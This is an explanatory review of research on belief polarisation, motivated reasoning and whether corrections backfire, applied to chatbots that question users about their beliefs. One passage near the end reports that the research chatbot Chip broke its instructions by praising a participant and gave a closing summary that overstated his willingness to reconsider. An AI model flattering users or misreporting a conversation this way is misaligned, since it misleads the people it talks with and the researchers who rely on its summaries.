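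The students' written thoughts didn't support this explanation. Those who had been thinking about a person they liked listed no more favourable thoughts than those who had done the quiz. Tesser and Cowan blame the measure, since the writing had no time limit and the quiz group could think of just as many favourable thoughts as they wrote. That is plausible, but the explanation still has only indirect support.

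Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, later found evidence that people's confidence in their thoughts matters separately from how many thoughts they have, and that it explains why the mere thought effect reverses when people have too much time. Clarkson, Valente and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Reflection on Attitude-Inconsistent Information*, explored whether people who fear being wrong use the time to consider points against their own view.

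When someone knows a lot about a subject, their belief about it is more like the eight-adjective description than the four-adjective one, so thinking about the belief may do little to strengthen it. The effect should be larger for a belief like Anna's about the Great Wall, which she had hardly considered before the chatbot asked.

Repeatedly evaluating something may also strengthen a person's view of it. Brauer (1995) cites experiments in which repeated exposure to something made attitudes towards it more extreme without any new information. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that people silently repeat their evaluation each time they encounter the thing. A chatbot that keeps restating a user's opinion to check that it has understood could have the same effect. *Unfreezing attitudes*, a talk on a mathematical model of attitudes, warns that a questionnaire before an experiment can also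 draw attention to a topic and "freeze" people's opinions on it. A control group that answers the same questionnaire keeps the comparison fair, but opinions in both groups may be harder to change than those of people outside the study.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

Tesser's students had no evidence to weigh. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied how people with strong opinions respond to evidence. They proposed that such people show biased assimilation, accepting evidence for their own side at face value and examining evidence against it critically. They also expected mixed evidence to push the two sides further apart.

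Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the original procedure in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and selected 48 with strong and consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students first saw only a study's result and rated how far it had changed their opinion, from −8 to +8. They then read about the study's methods and criticisms of it, judged its quality, wrote an essay explaining their judgement, and rated the change in their opinion again.

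Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favoured deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other study for how well it was conducted. Opponents rated the other study 1.8 points higher. In the table of reported changes below, a positive number means a move in favour of the death penalty.

| What the students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only, "it deters" | +1.3 | +0.4 |
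| Result only, "it does not deter" | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Full details, "it deters" | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Full details, "it does not deter" | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Both groups said their views had moved in the direction of the evidence when they had seen only the results. They reported moving apart only after reading the details and criticisms and writing about them. If those reports are accurate, a chatbot that asks "How good is that evidence?" could prompt people to explain the evidence away.

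There is good reason to doubt these reports, however, because Lord and colleagues asked students how much they had changed instead of comparing their opinions before and after the experiment. A supporter who says she is now "more in favour" may only be saying which side she is on. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of opinions about violent video games, later researchers again found polarisation when they asked people to report their own change, but not when they measured it. If anything, the two sides' measured attitudes moved closer together. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) found that people who judged the evidence with more bias also reported more change, but both measures relied on what people said, so the link doesn't show that their opinions moved.

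Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found genuine polarisation after mixed evidence, but infrequently. They distinguish people whose moderate views become extreme from people who start out neutral and take a side. The second group has formed an opinion, and it would be odd to call that entrenchment.

### Looking for faults on the other side

Motivated reasoning is the usual explanation for why people judge evidence so unevenly. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposes that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't. The bias enters when they search their memory. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers more of her successes than her failures, and doesn't notice that she would have remembered different things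 if she had wanted to believe something else. Ben would easily recall his three reasons but might not recall his two reservations at all.

People can also be motivated to get the right answer. Kunda reports experiments in which people who expected to have to justify their judgements relied less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays and gave less weight to whatever they had heard first. In the experiments that varied the timing, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information. By that standard, a Socratic chatbot that asks Anna to justify something she learned at school would be asking years too late. Careful thought can also make judgements worse. In another experiment Kunda cites, people who expected to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant details.

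*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments on motivated reasoning, with 126 and 136 politics students. The students read eight arguments from real political groups, four for and four against either gun control or affirmative action, and rated the strength of each. The researchers told them to set their feelings aside and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

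Students with strong views or a lot of political knowledge still rated arguments on their own side higher, and spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on opposing arguments. When students in the second experiment listed their thoughts about four of the arguments, nearly everything they wrote about the opposing ones was critical. In another task they could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, knowing only which group each came from. The most knowledgeable students chose arguments from groups on their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time.

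Taber and Lodge agreed that self-reported change was weak evidence of polarisation, so they measured attitudes with six questions before and after each task. They fitted a line predicting each student's later position from the earlier one. A slope above 1 would mean that students had moved further apart. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was about 1.27. Two such students who began 20 points apart on a 100-point scale would end about 25 points apart. Regression to the mean can't explain this, since it would pull the slope below 1.

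Students who judged the arguments more evenly did not polarise, which fits the theory. But most of these subgroups had only about 40 people, and bias and knowledge were not randomly assigned, so the students who polarised may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about politics.

The result for knowledgeable students seems to conflict with Tesser and Cowan's finding that people who already knew more about an invented person changed their views less. This may be because knowledge leaves people less to fill in when they are only thinking, but gives them more objections when they have an opposing argument to answer.

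Taber and Lodge also checked whether listing thoughts was itself polarising. Half of the students in the second experiment wrote down their thoughts before the final attitude questions and half afterwards, and the order made no significant difference. So a chatbot that asks people to spell out their objections to an argument may not entrench their views any more than reading and rating the argument already has.

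### Both sides moving the same way

Measuring how evidence affects opinions requires giving different people different evidence, which Lord and colleagues had not done. Guess and Coppock did this in three experiments, each time looking separately at people who started on opposite sides.

In the first experiment, 2,122 Americans took part about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw a chart linking strict gun laws to fewer gun deaths and injuries, some saw a chart linking them to more, and a control group saw neither. Among people who had favoured stricter laws, the chart against gun control reduced support for them by about 7 percentage points. Most of the other effects were close to zero.

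The second experiment used videos about the minimum wage. People who had favoured a high minimum wage lowered their preferred figure by $1.70 an hour after two videos against raising it, compared with people who saw one video from each side. People who had favoured a low minimum wage raised their figure by about $0.60 after two videos in favour of raising it, although that estimate was less certain.

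The third experiment was again about the death penalty and had 686 participants, according to the paper's later *Errata*. Each participant read two invented studies modelled on the originals, and was randomly assigned a pair that was for deterrence, against it, inconclusive or mixed. Reading two studies in favour instead of two against raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a 7-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

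Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. Guess and Coppock also looked at the 118 people in the third experiment who, like the Stanford students, had read one study on each side. These people preferred the study that agreed with them and said they had moved further apart. Their answers closely matched the 1979 pattern, so a change in people can't be the only reason the later experiment led to a different conclusion. Apparently people can rate a study poorly and still move a little towards its conclusion.

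Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a few people who moved the other way. They also suspected that evidence might drive people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* tested something close to this by sending people to the other side's extreme news sites, but found few signs that doing so pushed them away.

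Given these results, biased assimilation is unlikely to entrench beliefs in most conversations where a chatbot supplies evidence. We can infer much less from them about an AI that only asks questions. Guess and Coppock's participants answered questions about each death-penalty study and wrote about it, but all of them did so, so the comparison measures only the effect of the evidence. Ben received no evidence, and his confidence rose because of what he remembered.

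### Moving apart without wanting to

Adding evidence to log-odds is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Two people can both follow this rule and end up further apart if they disagree about what the evidence means, even when neither wants a particular answer.

Two people can reason well from the same evidence and still end up further apart. Suppose a city council announces that its car ban has cut pollution. Cara thinks there is a 60% chance that it has, and Dev thinks there is a 40% chance. Cara believes the council would make this announcement 80% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so hearing it doubles her odds. Dev has seen the council claim success mainly when its policies have failed, so he puts those figures at 40% and 80%, and hearing the announcement halves his odds. Cara's estimate rises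 to 75% and Dev's falls to 25%, which widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 50.

*Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) offers a different explanation, using a mathematical model in which taking in information requires effort, as reading a long report does. Because of this effort, people who start with different beliefs can draw opposite conclusions from the same information. In the basic model, the probability of polarisation is never more than 50%, and people who start with identical beliefs do not polarise.

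In the experiments by Lord and colleagues and by Taber and Lodge, the higher ratings people gave to evidence and arguments for their own side can't show that they were defending a belief they wanted to keep. Someone with good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder should suspect a flaw in a study that finds otherwise and read it more slowly. Taber and Lodge concede that such scepticism can be reasonable when a person has thought hard about an issue. Even their students' preference for arguments from their own side could reflect trust in the groups making them, although favouring those arguments was a poor way to prepare to explain both sides.

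Differing prior beliefs can't as easily explain the results of the accuracy experiments in Kunda's review. When researchers randomly choose who will expect to justify a judgement, the groups start with similar beliefs on average, so any difference in their results must come from that expectation. But these experiments show the effect of wanting to be right rather than wanting a particular answer.

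*The Fake News Effect* (2020) comes closer to isolating the wish to believe what favours one's own party. Participants answered factual questions with a median guess, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether to trust its source. If the guess is a median, both messages are equally plausible, so neither should make the source seem more reliable. Yet people put more trust in messages that favoured their political party, and were more likely to change their guesses to follow them. Different starting beliefs about the answer can't explain this, because each message was relative to the person's own guess. This reasoning assumes that people reported their medians accurately. Someone who privately expected a higher number than she entered would have reason to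 trust a "higher" message even if she didn't want it to be true.

People can also adopt a view they had no earlier wish to defend. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people for their political opinions and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. One group then had to confirm the altered answers, and another had to confirm them and give arguments for them. Participants corrected only half of the alterations. Attitudes in both groups shifted toward the altered answers, and the shift was still there a week later. Loyalty to their original opinions would have had the opposite effect.

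This matters for a street-epistemology chatbot like Chip, which was instructed to end with a summary of how willing people were to reconsider. If people miss half of the cases in which someone else has reversed their answers, they may well accept a summary that exaggerates their doubts. The summary could then weaken their beliefs even if the questions had no effect.

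## Do corrections backfire?

Large studies have found almost no sign of the backfire effect, in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. The fear of it comes largely from much smaller experiments with 327 American students. Street epistemologists began leaving facts out of their conversations partly because of this fear. If corrections often backfired, a chatbot that only asks questions would have a clear advantage over one that supplies evidence.

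### Iraq's missing weapons

For *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article in autumn 2005. The article described a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also reported the CIA's finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and no programme to make them when American forces invaded in 2003.

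The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. Among the other 97 students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it.

Nyhan and Reifler also fitted a line to the ratings, scoring ideology from −3 (very liberal) to +3 (very conservative):

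effect of the correction = 0.24 + 0.36 × ideology

By this estimate, the correction lowered agreement by about 0.8 points among very liberal students and raised it by about 1.3 points among very conservative ones. But the estimate is based on small numbers of students. If about half of the conservatives read the correction, the jump from 32% to 64% is a difference of roughly five people.

Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people silently argue against unwelcome facts. If they argue hard enough, they end up with more reasons in mind for their old view than they started with, much as Ben did when he recalled why he supported the car ban.

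When they repeated the experiment in spring 2006 with new students, the correction instead made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. They suggest, among other explanations, that conservatives may have cared less about the war by then, or followed the Bush administration as it moved on to other justifications. Among students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, the correction still failed to persuade conservatives, but only eight people in that group were right of centre.

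The wording also changed between 2005 and 2006. The 2005 statement ended with the claim that Saddam "was able to hide or destroy these weapons", and the correction mentioned that he had decided in the 1990s to destroy his chemical stockpiles. A conservative who accepted that Iraq had no weapons left could have agreed with the statement because it seemed to explain why none remained. In 2006 neither the statement nor the correction mentioned destroying anything. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that the simpler wording may have left less room for argument.

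The 2006 students also read Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped increase government revenue. Some also read a correction pointing out that revenue had fallen from $2 trillion in 2000 to $1.8 trillion in 2003. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who didn't read the correction agreed that the tax cuts had raised revenue, compared with 67% of those who did. This is better evidence of backfire than the weapons result, because the group was larger and the statement was simple.

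A third article dealt with a falsehood more likely to appeal to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. The correction worked on centrists and conservatives and had no significant effect on liberals, but it did not backfire. One more test, reported in a footnote, used a claim from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* and produced no important results. So two of the five tests produced a backfire effect across conservatives as a group, and one of those two results reversed a few months later.

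Distrust of the media doesn't easily explain the two positive results. Conservatives who distrusted the article could have ignored the correction, which would have left their agreement unchanged. In 2006 Nyhan and Reifler also attributed the articles at random to either the *New York Times* or Fox News, and the source made no significant difference.

### Fifty-two issues

In 2019 the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published a much larger test of the effect. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected claims by American politicians on 52 issues, including polarised ones where backfire seemed most likely. One article, for example, quoted the Republican Paul Ryan's claim that Barack Obama stood for an unlimited right to abortion. The correction was that abortions had fallen steadily during Obama's first term.

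None of the 52 corrections backfired. Corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). Flynn and Li report in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* that corrections did not backfire even when the politician who made the false claim was on the participant's own side.

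In an earlier draft, which covered 8,100 people and 36 topics, only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired (Poynter, 2016). A simpler phrasing of that correction did not backfire. One backfire in 36 tests could easily be chance, but it would be a striking coincidence for it to occur on the same topic as in 2005. The wording of that item is a more likely cause than a general habit of resisting facts, which would have affected other topics too.

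Flynn and Li think the results mean that most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction. This is plausible for someone reading an article alone, but a chatbot can ask for that effort. If it states a fact and then asks "What do you make of that?", a person who would otherwise not have argued with the fact has to come up with a reply.

In *Debunking*, a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate, Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that debunking worked less well when people had come up with reasons to support the misinformation. The corrections still helped, so this isn't backfire, but it is a drawback of asking people for their reasons before giving them facts. The drawback can't always be large, since Costello and colleagues asked for reasons first and still reduced conspiracy beliefs.

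Nyhan no longer treats backfire as the reason false political beliefs last. In *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*, Nyhan (2024) refers readers to his article "Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions".

### Threatened worldviews and familiar falsehoods

Psychologists have proposed two reasons why a correction might backfire. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, call them the worldview and familiarity versions. In the worldview version, a correction threatens something a person cares about, and the person defends it. Nyhan and Reifler tested this version.

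In the familiarity version of the backfire effect, a correction could strengthen a false belief even in someone with no motive to defend it. People are more likely to believe a claim they have met before, a tendency called the illusory truth effect, and a correction usually repeats the claim it denies. For example, Anna might read that astronauts can't see the Great Wall from the Moon. A month later, she might remember only that she had read something about seeing the wall from the Moon, and be more inclined to believe it's visible from there than if she had read nothing.

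Almost all the evidence for the worldview backfire effect comes from subgroups, and these differ from study to study. Swire-Thompson and colleagues list reports of backfire among people with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. If threatened worldviews reliably caused backfire, the same kinds of people should show it each time. In 2017, Haglin repeated an earlier vaccine experiment with identical methods and found no backfire.

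In *Processing political misinformation*, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) tested explanations correcting false statements that Donald Trump had made while campaigning. They found no worldview backfire in either of two experiments, and people's belief in the statements stayed below its original level after the explanations.

The evidence for the familiarity version is even weaker. The idea goes back to an unpublished study in which people who read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine came to view vaccination less favourably than people who hadn't seen it. Others have failed to replicate the study. Even if the result was sound, threatened worldviews could explain it as well as familiarity does, because the flyer was about vaccines.

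A fairer test uses claims that people have never heard, because any familiarity with the claim then comes from the correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, compared people who had read only a fact-check with people who had seen neither the claim nor the fact-check. In their first experiment, they found a small backfire effect after a week. They then registered a prediction that the effect would recur and added a group who answered immediately, when people should still remember the correction. According to a later summary by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, corrections of new misinformation generally did not leave people believing it more than the control group did.

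*Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) describes a repeat of an experiment in which a leaflet of myths and facts had appeared to backfire. The researchers added a leaflet that listed only the myths, labelled as myths. This should have been especially likely to backfire, because readers had little else to remember. They asked several questions about each belief before the leaflet, just after it and a week later, and found no familiarity backfire.

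Repeating a falsehood may even help if a correction comes with it. The 2020 review cites a meta-analysis of ten studies in which repeating the misconception made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds. It also cites experiments outside that meta-analysis in which corrections worked better when the misconception was repeated just before them, perhaps because this helped people notice the conflict. There is therefore little reason for a chatbot to avoid restating a false belief, as long as a clear correction follows. But a question-only AI never supplies a correction, so if it keeps restating the belief, the ordinary illusory truth effect might apply, and repetition would make the belief seem truer.

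### How an unreliable question can look like backfire

Some apparent backfire may come from the questions used to measure belief. A question is reliable if people who haven't changed their minds give about the same answer when asked again. Researchers estimate this with the test-retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second.

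Suppose 1,000 people rate Anna's claim about the Great Wall on two occasions, and nothing happens in between. The average stays the same, the standard deviation is 25 points both times, and the test-retest correlation is 0.7. The standard deviation of the individual changes is then:

25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 19.4

If the changes follow a bell curve, about 30% of people will score at least 10 points higher. Backfire can't explain these increases, because nobody has corrected these people.

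Now suppose a correction lowers everyone's true belief by 5 points. A person's answer then has to drift upwards by 15 points to show a rise of 10, and about 22% will do so. A researcher who interviewed only these 220 people might conclude that the correction had entrenched their belief, even though it had weakened everyone's belief. A more reliable question would produce fewer such cases.

| Test-retest correlation | Rise of 10+ points, no true change | Rise of 10+ points, true fall of 5 |
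|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 9% |

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues looked for this pattern in two experiments, with 388 and 532 people (*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, 2022). They used 21 false claims, some about important subjects such as the gender pay gap and others trivial, such as the claim that the British spread Marmite is mostly made of meat. People rated each claim from 0 to 10. One of two groups then read a short correction, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

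The researchers counted how many people raised their rating of a claim by at least two points. In the first experiment, about 13% did so after a correction and 24% without one. In the second, the figures were about 14% and 25%, although the paper's text assigns them to the wrong groups. The share of people whose ratings rose this much was not significantly higher after a correction than without one for any single claim.

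When ratings of a claim were less reliable, more people's ratings rose after a correction, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and the share who rose. The arithmetic above makes these correlations almost inevitable, because an unreliable question will produce more rises whether or not some of them are real. The comparison with the control group is more informative, because noise affects both groups and the corrected group still had far fewer rises.

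The same experiments tested both versions of the theory. Belief was no more likely to rise after a correction when people considered the claim important or had believed it strongly. It did rise more often for new claims, as the familiarity version predicts, but ratings of those claims were also the least reliable, probably because people had no settled opinions about them. Once the researchers accounted for reliability, novelty explained nothing further in the first experiment and a little in the second.

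In the control groups, average belief in the false claims rose slightly over the three weeks, consistent with the illusory truth effect. Measuring only the corrected group would have hidden this rise and understated how much the corrections helped.

Unreliable measurement may explain some of the earlier reports of backfire. The 2020 review found backfire in 37% of cases where researchers measured a belief with one question, but in only 8% where they used several, which is usually more reliable. Studies that used one question may also differ in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive.

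Nyhan and Reifler measured each belief with one question, which they asked only once, so drift between two ratings can't explain their results. But their groups were small. If two groups of 16 people have the same true average, and the standard deviation is again 25, their measured averages will differ by 10 points or more in about a quarter of experiments. Chance differences that large can easily make backfire appear in one small subgroup and disappear in the next experiment. Wood and Porter measured agreement in much the same way but had far more people, so chance differences between their groups tended to be smaller.

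### Corrections that fail, fade or change only the facts

A correction can fail or fade without backfiring. Suppose people like Anna would rate the claim about the wall at 78 if nobody corrected them. If they still rate it at 78 after a correction, the correction has failed. If their rating drops to 40 but is back at 75 a month later, its effect has faded, which psychologists call belief regression. The correction has backfired only if their rating ends up above 78.

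There is also the continued influence effect, in which people accept a correction but go on using the false information. Ben might read that the nearby town's sales figures were wrong and agree, but still mention the town's thriving shops the next time someone asks him about the car ban.

People can also accept a fact without changing related attitudes. Trump's supporters in the 2017 experiments believed his false statements less after a correction but did not change how they planned to vote. Nyhan and Reifler describe an older experiment in which giving Illinois residents facts about welfare did not change their opinions on welfare policy. In a follow-up, the researchers asked students how much of the national budget went to welfare and how much should, then immediately told some of them the true figure. This did change opinions, perhaps because the gap between the students' estimates and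 the true figure was hard to miss. A Socratic questioner could likewise ask for an estimate and a preference before giving the true figure.

Estimates of the average effect of corrections vary widely across meta-analyses. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Chan and colleagues found large effects of debunking (*d* between 1.14 and 1.33), but also found that much of the misinformation's influence remained. The experiments they analyzed first presented people with misinformation and then debunked it. People are probably readier to drop a claim they have just heard than one they have believed for years.

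Two of the same researchers later found a much smaller figure for false claims about science. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) combined 205 effects from studies with 60,861 participants. The average *d* was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43, so the true average could be zero. Corrections were more effective when they were detailed, when the issue was not politically polarised, and when people probably already knew both sides of it. They were less effective on health topics.

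The average effect for conspiracy beliefs is similar but more precisely estimated. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis by Lukasz Stasielowicz in the *European Journal of Social Psychology*, covers 273 effects from 56 samples and 27,996 people. The average effect was 0.16 (plausible range 0.12 to 0.20), which is a fall of 4 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Interventions that followed several recommendations, such as checking specific claims and tailoring the content to the belief, could have effects above 0.3, or about 7.5 points.

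An earlier review, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), was more pessimistic. It examined 25 studies with 7,179 people in total and concluded that most of the interventions were ineffective. But many of those studies could have missed an effect of 0.16, so the two reviews disagree less than they seem to. A study needs about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and these studies averaged fewer than 300 people across all groups.

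The conspiracy estimate also has serious weaknesses. Stasielowicz judged 82% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, partly because participants can often guess what an experiment is for and may answer accordingly. Few studies measured beliefs again after days or weeks, so the average mostly reflects the effect just after the intervention. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports Stasielowicz's view that checking dates, numbers and internal contradictions tends to work better than teaching general rules of scepticism. This is a bad sign for a chatbot that only asks people how they know things, although few of the studies involved chatbots.

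### When a correction might still backfire

Stasielowicz also told Dolan that some interventions "even seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking". The average effect across the 273 estimates was small, and many of the estimates came from small studies, so chance alone would make some interventions appear harmful. But the results varied substantially between studies, and a clumsy intervention could well do harm even if the average effect is close to zero.

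Researchers also use the word "backfire" for other kinds of harm. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) tested short videos that teach people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. After some videos, people did worse at judging content that wasn't manipulative, felt less confident about spotting manipulation, or were more willing to share certain manipulative posts. These effects were mostly small, and none involved people believing a corrected falsehood more strongly. The poorer judgement of non-manipulative content looks more like general doubt, since one explanation the researchers offer is that people became too suspicious and saw manipulation in harmless content.

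Real backfire seems most likely when a correction reaches people who have never heard the false claim. If a newspaper announces that a local baker does not put sawdust in her bread, readers who had not heard the rumour may wonder why the paper needed to deny it. People normally assume that a speaker has a reason for saying something, and here the obvious reason is that the rumour has some basis.

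*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) followed up an experiment in which Autry and Duarte had found that standalone corrections backfired. The new experiments showed no backfire, either immediately or after a week. In a further experiment, readers who had reason to be sceptical of the correction relied more on the false claim when answering open-ended questions than people who had read nothing about it. Their answers on rating scales showed no such effect. Backfire on one of two measures is thin evidence, but scepticism about the correction is a specific condition that researchers can test again.

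That condition could arise in a conversation with an AI. The correction would be odd if the chatbot, unprompted, denied something the user never believed, and the user would be sceptical if they distrusted the company behind the chatbot. The chatbot could avoid the problem by asking what the user believes before correcting anything. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, as excerpted by Cook and BaerbelW (2020), advises people not to hold back a correction for fear of backfire, and the evidence supports that advice when someone already holds the false belief.

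## What happens when an AI only asks questions?

Before 2024, nobody had tested street epistemology on a large representative sample, because long conversations with human questioners cost too much. Meyer and colleagues avoided that cost by using Chip, their chatbot that only asks questions. In April 2024 they surveyed 2,036 American adults, using quotas to match the census on age, sex, race, income and education. Belief in conspiracy theories fell after people talked with Chip, but it fell about as much among people who only typed an answer to one question in a text box. The experiment had no untreated group, so the researchers could not measure how much belief would have fallen without either exercise.

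### Chip against a text box

Participants rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. Some were familiar, such as the theory that President Kennedy's assassin did not act alone. Others were more obscure, such as the theory that Taylor Swift's involvement with a Kansas City Chiefs player was part of a secret plan to win Joe Biden the 2024 election. For each person, the researchers picked a theory rated at least 6 and as close to 8 as possible.

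Some people then chatted with Chip about their theory for around five minutes. Others got a reasons prompt or a reservations prompt and typed their answer in a text box. For a comparison with ordinary beliefs, the researchers gave a quarter of the participants the reservations prompt about a statement on food that they agreed with, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone rated their statement again straight afterwards.

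The researchers excluded people who agreed with none of the statements, and their main regression covers 1,236 people, or about 300 in each group. Ratings fell significantly in all four groups. Given the group sizes and how much individual changes varied, a fall has to be about 0.2 points out of 10 to reach significance, so each group's average must have dropped by at least that much. The table shows how much further ratings fell in the three conspiracy groups than in the food group, after adjusting for age, education, gender and ethnicity.

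| Task | Extra fall compared with food | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with Chip | 0.06 | −0.26 to 0.37 |
| List reasons | 0.03 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| List reservations | 0.30 | −0.02 to 0.61 |

No two groups differed significantly. Chip's group did slightly better than the people who listed reasons and 0.24 points worse than the people who listed reservations. An experiment of this size would miss a true difference of less than about 0.3 points more often than not, so Chip could still be better or worse than writing a list in a text box. But if conversation were what makes street epistemology work, five minutes with a chatbot following eleven steps of instructions should have shown a clear advantage.

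One possible reason is that Chip asked for both reasons and reservations. If people make Ben's mistake and count recalled points as new evidence, the reasons would raise their confidence and the reservations would lower it. The three groups fall in the order this predicts, with Chip in the middle. But the gap between listing reasons and listing reservations is only 0.26 points and could be due to chance.

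Another reason may be that Chip often had little to work with, as the two sample conversations that Meyer and colleagues published suggest. A participant nicknamed Francis believed that someone had murdered Jeffrey Epstein to protect his criminal network, and came to believe it because there had "always been chatter". When Chip asked how Francis would view evidence for the official account, Francis answered that they would have to accept proof nobody could deny, which commits a person to very little. The researchers had told Chip never to evaluate or praise an answer, but it replied that this "highlights your adaptability to information", and in its closing summary it described Francis as willing to change position.

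The other participant believed that the US Food and Drug Administration was hiding natural cures. When Chip asked for specific evidence, this person talked about crime in New York, and Chip moved on to ask about doubts. A human questioner might have brought the conversation back to the cures, and an AI that presented evidence could have explained how the agency approves drugs. These are only two conversations and may not be typical.

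Meyer and colleagues give the range of eligible starting ratings as 6 to 10 in their methods section, but as 6 to 9 when discussing their results, because they wanted people with some doubts. Including people who started at 10 would exaggerate the average drop, since their ratings could only stay the same or fall. These people would also have no reservations to list. The researchers preferred ratings near 8, which should have kept the number of such people low, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

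### How far would ratings have fallen anyway?

The lack of an untreated group matters much more. Meyer and colleagues chose beliefs because people had rated them highly, so regression to the mean would have lowered the second ratings even if nobody had reflected. Suppose ratings of a theory average 5 across the whole sample, the chosen ones average 8, and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.9. The expected fall without treatment is then 0.3 points, which would have been large enough to be statistically significant here.

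Costello and colleagues' control group gives a rough idea of the real figure. Belief in that group fell by 1.4 points out of 100, or 0.14 on Chip's scale. But those people had described a conspiracy theory in their own words, while Chip's users had only agreed with a statement on a list. Opinions picked from a list are probably less settled and drift further.

An untreated group could also have revealed entrenchment. Listing reasons may have strengthened beliefs slightly while drift lowered the ratings by more, which would agree with Crawford and Ruscio's finding about people who justified their political views. Meyer and colleagues count the fall after the reasons prompt as evidence that reflection weakens beliefs, but their design only compares one task with another, so it can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

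The food group doesn't fill the gap, because its members reflected too. It does help show whether reflection corrects false beliefs or makes people doubt their beliefs in general, since two groups answered the same prompt about their reservations, one about a conspiracy theory and one about food. Ratings of the conspiracy theories fell by 0.30 points more, with a *p* of about .07. If that difference is real, thinking about doubts weakens belief in conspiracy theories more than it weakens everyday beliefs, which we would expect if conspiracy theories have weaker support. But the researchers chose the food statements differently, taking the first of up to three that a person agreed with, so the two sets of ratings may have changed by different amounts even without reflection.

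Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection weakened ordinary beliefs about as much as it weakened conspiracy theories. They warn that someone could use the same method to weaken true beliefs, at least for a while. As an advantage, they point out that a chatbot that states no facts can't mislead people with invented ones. Both points seem right, because Chip asks its questions in the same way whether or not the belief is true.

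### The people who did not change

Before the task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to them that their view of the statement was accurate. Those who called it "extremely important" did not change significantly in any group, while those who cared least changed in every group.

Meyer and colleagues suspect that the question measured confidence instead. Someone who is sure the FDA hides cures will naturally say that being right about it matters. Drift could also explain the result, because people who don't care about a statement tend to rate it carelessly, so their ratings vary more from one answer to the next.

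However, drift should have produced the same pattern in every group, and people who listed their reasons barely showed it. In the regression, people who cared least about accuracy lowered their ratings by about 0.6 points less after listing reasons than after talking with Chip. Perhaps recalling a few reasons helps sustain a loosely held belief. This difference was the only one of six such comparisons to reach significance, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

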